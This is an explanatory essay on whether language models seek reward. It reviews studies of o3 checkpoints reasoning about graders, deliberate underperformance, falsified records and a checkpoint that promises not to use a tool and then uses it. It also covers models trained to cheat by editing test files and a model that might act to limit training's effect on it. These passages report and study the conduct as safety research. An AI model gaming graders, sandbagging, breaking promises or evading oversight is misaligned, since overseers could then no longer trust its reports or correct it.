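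Turner did not think reward hacking refuted his claim. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by writing a test's expected outputs directly into a program. Turner's claim was about systems that try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and a model that writes in the outputs may only have learned to make tests pass. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models almost never did, and Turner counts this as evidence for his claim.

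But a system can want reward without tampering with it, just as a student who wants high marks usually studies instead of altering the marks. Turner acknowledges that evidence about this more ordinary reward-seeking was missing. He also sets a stricter standard than Højmark and colleagues, counting reward as a system's goal only if the system reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't have both. A model could fall well short of that standard while its beliefs about a grader still affect much of what it does.

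### Different motives, equal reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a more general account in 2025, which they call the behavioural selection model. Training changes a model according to its behaviour, so a motive survives if it produces rewarded behaviour in training. Very different motives can do this.

One model might aim for the reward itself. Another might aim for long-term influence, and seek reward because developers will change or abandon a model that scores badly. A third might have no overall aim but a mixture of narrower ones that suit its training tasks, such as making tests pass and sounding helpful. If all three behave identically in training, they receive the same scores, which therefore provide no basis for favouring one over another.

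The differences appear when circumstances change. The first model has no particular reason to behave well when it isn't being scored. The second may stop behaving well once it has influence that its developers cannot take back. The third will probably keep making tests pass and sounding helpful even where neither is useful, but is unlikely to pursue an ambitious plan it has never practised. More generally, a model that represents its own training may act to limit the training's effect on it.

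Mallen acknowledges that the account leaves out what a model might conclude by reflecting on its own aims. It also doesn't predict which motive will develop, but the policy-gradient rule gives some idea of what that depends on. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in a proportion p of its attempts at a task. On average, its tendency to do so changes by

learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with such reasoning − average reward without it)

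This is the formula for the simulated rat, with reasoning about the grader in place of pressing the lever. If the model reasons this way in 1 attempt out of 100, and this raises its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7, the change is about 0.002 times the learning rate. If it already reasons this way half of the time, the change is 25 times as large. Reasoning about graders therefore spreads slowly at first, and it stops spreading if the model meanwhile becomes good enough at the task to earn 0.7 without it.

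Training on varied tasks could favor reward-seeking. A trick for sorting lists doesn't help with translation, but asking what the grader will check might help with both, so every task could strengthen that habit. This would make reward-seeking harder to remove than the CoinRun agent's mistake, which researchers corrected by varying the coin's position. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that predicts its grader correctly will score well wherever the coin is.

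### What models write about their graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of this reasoning is about graders. In March 2026, OpenAI reported how this changed while it was training its o3 model to solve difficult problems, before any safety training. The company tested whether the model would behave honestly and follow instructions. The model wrote that it might be in this kind of test in 2 per cent of cases early on and 20.6 per cent later, although it had not trained on such tests. It also wrote more often about scoring and monitoring in general, including while it was working on hard engineering problems.

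Longer reasoning does not fully explain why the model wrote more about graders. In a test where it could falsify records, the share of runs that mentioned oversight rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Another test had two versions. In one, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release, and in the other, that a low score would. Its reasoning about being tested increased over training only in the first version. Later checkpoints also searched their files for a grader more often.

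A model's motive is hard to infer from such writing. Turner lists several things a model might mean when it writes that it should do something to get a higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating what AI systems say in the stories it learned from. It might want reward as a means to something else, or want reward itself. OpenAI also could not tell from the model's reasoning why it misbehaved in these tests. In one test, the model considered more and more possibilities about what was being rewarded over the period, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

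Safety training had mixed effects on this reasoning. In the test with the falsified records, the model mentioned oversight or grading in 54.9 per cent of runs before the later stages of training and in 2.7 per cent when OpenAI released it. Falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a programming test with an impossible task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In the test where a high score would prevent release, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. The large decline in mentions of oversight in the first test is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped considering oversight or may only have stopped writing about it.

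Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI searched a sample of ChatGPT conversations and confirmed instances of it in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

If a model acts on its beliefs about a grader, changing those beliefs should change what it does. The obvious way to change them is to state the grader's preferences in the model's instructions, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Another model's choice looked like loyalty to users, but it wrote that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

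The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the models. They generated thousands of memos, articles, transcripts and other documents set in a world where the belief was true, then trained the models to predict them. The documents described what a grader or some other authority favoured, but not how AI models responded. If the documents had shown models complying, the trained models might simply have imitated them.

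The first beliefs concerned matters of taste in programming. One was whether to build a list in Python with a comprehension, which is a single compact expression, or step by step in a loop, when either would work. Others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors quietly or let the program stop.

Suppose a model learns that graders reward comprehensions, and then writes more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, since graders are supposed to reward what users want. The researchers call this kind of inference belief transfer, and it made their early measurements unusable. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents only that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions.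 Models shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the shift whom a model was trying to please.

The solution was to train two copies of the model. One learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, it is favoring what it believes the grader rewards over what it believes users want. A general preference for comprehensions, or an effect of reading so much about programming style, should affect both copies equally. The reversed copy is a control, like the rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment that came to dislike the free food.

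The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(first copy's rate of comprehensions) − logit(second copy's rate of comprehensions)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the other authority.

A difference in percentages would hide effects on behaviour that is already very common or very rare. In log-odds, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is an increase of 0.41, and so is a rise from 98 to about 98.7 per cent. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, so the researchers calculate each rate as if there had been two extra runs, one with the feature and one without.

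### Checking the method on known targets

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by first applying the method to models whose aims they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please. When the version trained to please the grader had to choose between the grader and users, it used comprehensions at rates that differed by 81 percentage points between the two beliefs.

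On three other sets of tasks, the versions trained to please graders and leadership still favoured their targets, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on all three. The researchers note that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its new aim least well. Both explanations are plausible, though the researchers offered them after seeing the result. This version had still moved towards users compared with the original model. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for ranking the authorities that one version follows. An accidental difference in how convincing the documents are could distort such a ranking, but it would affect both versions in a comparison.

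The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had rewarded for passing programming tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the short Python tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

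The documents did not mention editing test files. A narrow habit of editing them would not lead a model to replace its loops with comprehensions after coming to believe that graders like comprehensions. At least in gpt-oss-120b, rewarding the model for cheating had apparently produced a much more general tendency to follow the grader.

### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints of o3, again without safety training. They made 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three matters of style, six pairs drawn from four authorities, and two opposite beliefs. The fourth authority was a fictional European law on programming style, which the models had little reason to follow.

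On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other authorities. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The trend was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and less consistent on a set of real programming exercises and on tasks with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have been less inclined to follow graders on those tasks or may have failed to recall what they had learned from the documents.

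A later checkpoint might also absorb documents better, which would make any existing preference for the grader more visible. The gaps between the other authorities changed little, but this doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it absorbed the documents. The researchers examined this explanation and several others, and found that none adequately explained the rise.

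The most striking results concern honesty. In the promise task, a supervisor requires the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model can then complete a programming assignment only by breaking its promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each percentage below comes from about 300 runs.

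| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, these gaps are about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise in close to 87 per cent of runs before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded completing the task did not make it dishonest. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise. Deference to OpenAI's leadership can't explain this honesty, because the checkpoint had also learned that the leadership wanted the task completed.

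The early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before with either belief, perhaps because the documents contained so much about honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate.

In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then decided that the grader would not pass an honest admission that it could not finish, because the program's tests would fail. It promised never to use the tool and then used it. A second task, in which the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large gap at the late one.

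The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from checkpoints of a single training run, none of which is the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether its beliefs about graders did not affect its behavior or the procedure had failed. Training on the documents could also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not check for this by comparing the models broadly on unrelated tasks.

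### Beliefs about reward and the worth of reward

This experiment resembles outcome devaluation because the model learns something new away from the task and then faces the task without further training. The late checkpoint that had learned from documents that graders reward honesty kept its promises before any reward could have reinforced doing so, so it must have applied what it had learned to the choice it faced. If it kept its promises because it expected the grader to reward that, it was using a link between its action and a later outcome, which is foresight.

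But the documents changed which action would earn a reward, whereas devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth. The experiment is closer to telling the players of the pirate game which planet brought the attacks. A goal-directed action requires both a belief about which action earns the reward and a desire for that reward, and the experiment tests only the belief.

A model could pass such a test without wanting a high score. During training, it may have learned the rule of doing whatever graders favour, because that rule earned reward on many tasks. Its behaviour would change with new information about graders, but it would keep following the rule even if it no longer cared about scores. Similarly, a clerk may learn the inspectors' new preferences each year and fill in forms to suit them long after he has stopped caring about inspections.

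Devaluation would show whether a model is following a rule or acting on a desire for high scores, but nobody knows how to sate a language model with high scores. The nearest substitute might be to keep the grader's preferences the same and change what its scores lead to. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that the developers use the scores from a certain kind of task, and another copy that the developers delete those scores unread. If only the first copy followed the grader's preferences, the model's behaviour would depend on what a score leads to. If both did, they might be following a rule, but they might also value approval for its own sake, which a deleted score could still provide.

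### Offering a model what it prefers

Researchers can also approach the question through a model's desires, by offering it outcomes that it values differently. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this with seven language models from several companies in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Earlier work had found that when a model chooses between many pairs of outcomes, its choices form a consistent ranking. Some of these rankings are disturbing because they place people of some nationalities above others. If these rankings motivate a model, they could affect its work in ways that nobody intended.

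The researchers first established how each model ranked options in four areas: people of different religions, people from different countries, animal species and government policies. The rankings were consistent enough to predict an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had set aside. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. If its text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving a number of people from terminal illness.

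The model wrote each text twice, once when offered an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once when offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered. Further comparisons tested whether anything else in the instructions affected the quality of the texts.

| Comparison | Share of pairs won by the first text, without ties | 95% interval |
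|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first figure was about 50 per cent, as expected if the outcomes had no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. The models had room to improve, because urging them to do well improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. The preferred outcome still did not help when the model ranked the two outcomes further apart, or when the models could reason before writing their essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

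The exhortation may have changed style as much as effort. It lengthened the reports on technical failures by about 66 words and the essays by about 17, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But it also improved more specific qualities, such as the depth of an essay's argument and the fluency of a translation. Offering a preferred outcome had no reliable effect on any of the qualities that exhortation improved.

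Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking is not evidence that a model will work for what it ranks highly. Their results support this well, and habitual rats show a similar gap between preference and action when they press a lever for pellets they would refuse. The wider claim that these preferences never act as incentives would need evidence from other kinds of task. The researchers also did not test the most capable models of the time.

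### Why a model might follow graders but not work for pandas

The two studies concern different outcomes, so their findings need not conflict. In one, changing a model's beliefs about what would be rewarded greatly changed its behaviour. In the other, offering a model something it preferred, such as the rescue of giant pandas, made no difference. Reward training repeatedly adjusts a model according to a grader's scores, so a model that represents the grader can do better by taking it into account. Nothing comparable connects the model's essays with the rescue of pandas. A model could therefore be very sensitive to graders and still have no tendency to work for outcomes it ranks highly.

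The studies also differ in what the models had reason to believe. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into their models partly because a model might not believe an implausible statement in its instructions. A promise that a sponsor will save 1,000 people if an essay wins is also implausible. In the terms of Heyes and Dickinson's test, models given this promise may have had the desire for the outcome but not the belief that the essay would bring it about.

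The models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore what the sponsor offered. This weakens the explanation based on disbelief but does not rule it out. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so harmful wording might reduce the quality of a model's work whether or not the model expects any harm.

Telling a model that excellence is essential is also an ambiguous test, for a different reason. A reward-seeker should respond to this exhortation because it is direct evidence about how someone will judge the answer. But a model that simply follows instructions should respond too, and so should one that has learned to write longer and more polished answers whenever its instructions stress importance. Zhou and Ackerman could compare these explanations with the contrastive method, by giving the same exhortation to two copies of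 a model that had learned opposite things about whether graders reward extra effort.

### Graders inside the network

A model may also represent its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues summarize evidence from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity for signs that the model was taking a grader into account, and found them in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

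Anthropic trained probes on the internal activity of Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

That result suggests that the model uses the representation, but a fall in reward is weaker evidence than the redirected routes in Sokoban. The evidence would be stronger if altering the representation made the model follow a different, predictable preference of the grader without making the model less capable.

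These signs also cover only some of what models do. The 2026 essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", which is close to the distinction between habit and goal-directed action. The essay argues that much of current models' annoying behaviour is reflexive. For example, models often make their work look more successful than it is. According to the essay, it is easy to get Claude Opus to recognize that a user dislikes this, but almost impossible to get it to stop.

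In the discussion below the essay, one of Højmark's co-authors objects that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The essay's author replies that he already accepts this and cites the contrastive experiment as a source. They still disagree about how much of models' behaviour outside training and testing this explains. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation, so the same model might think about graders while programming and rely on simpler habits in conversation.

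The essay's evidence comes largely from its author's own experience with the models, and a behaviour can persist without being a reflex. Telling Opus that a user dislikes exaggerated claims of success changes what it believes about the user, so it should stop making them if it is trying to please the user. But if it believes that a grader would still favour such claims, it could keep making them to get the reward.
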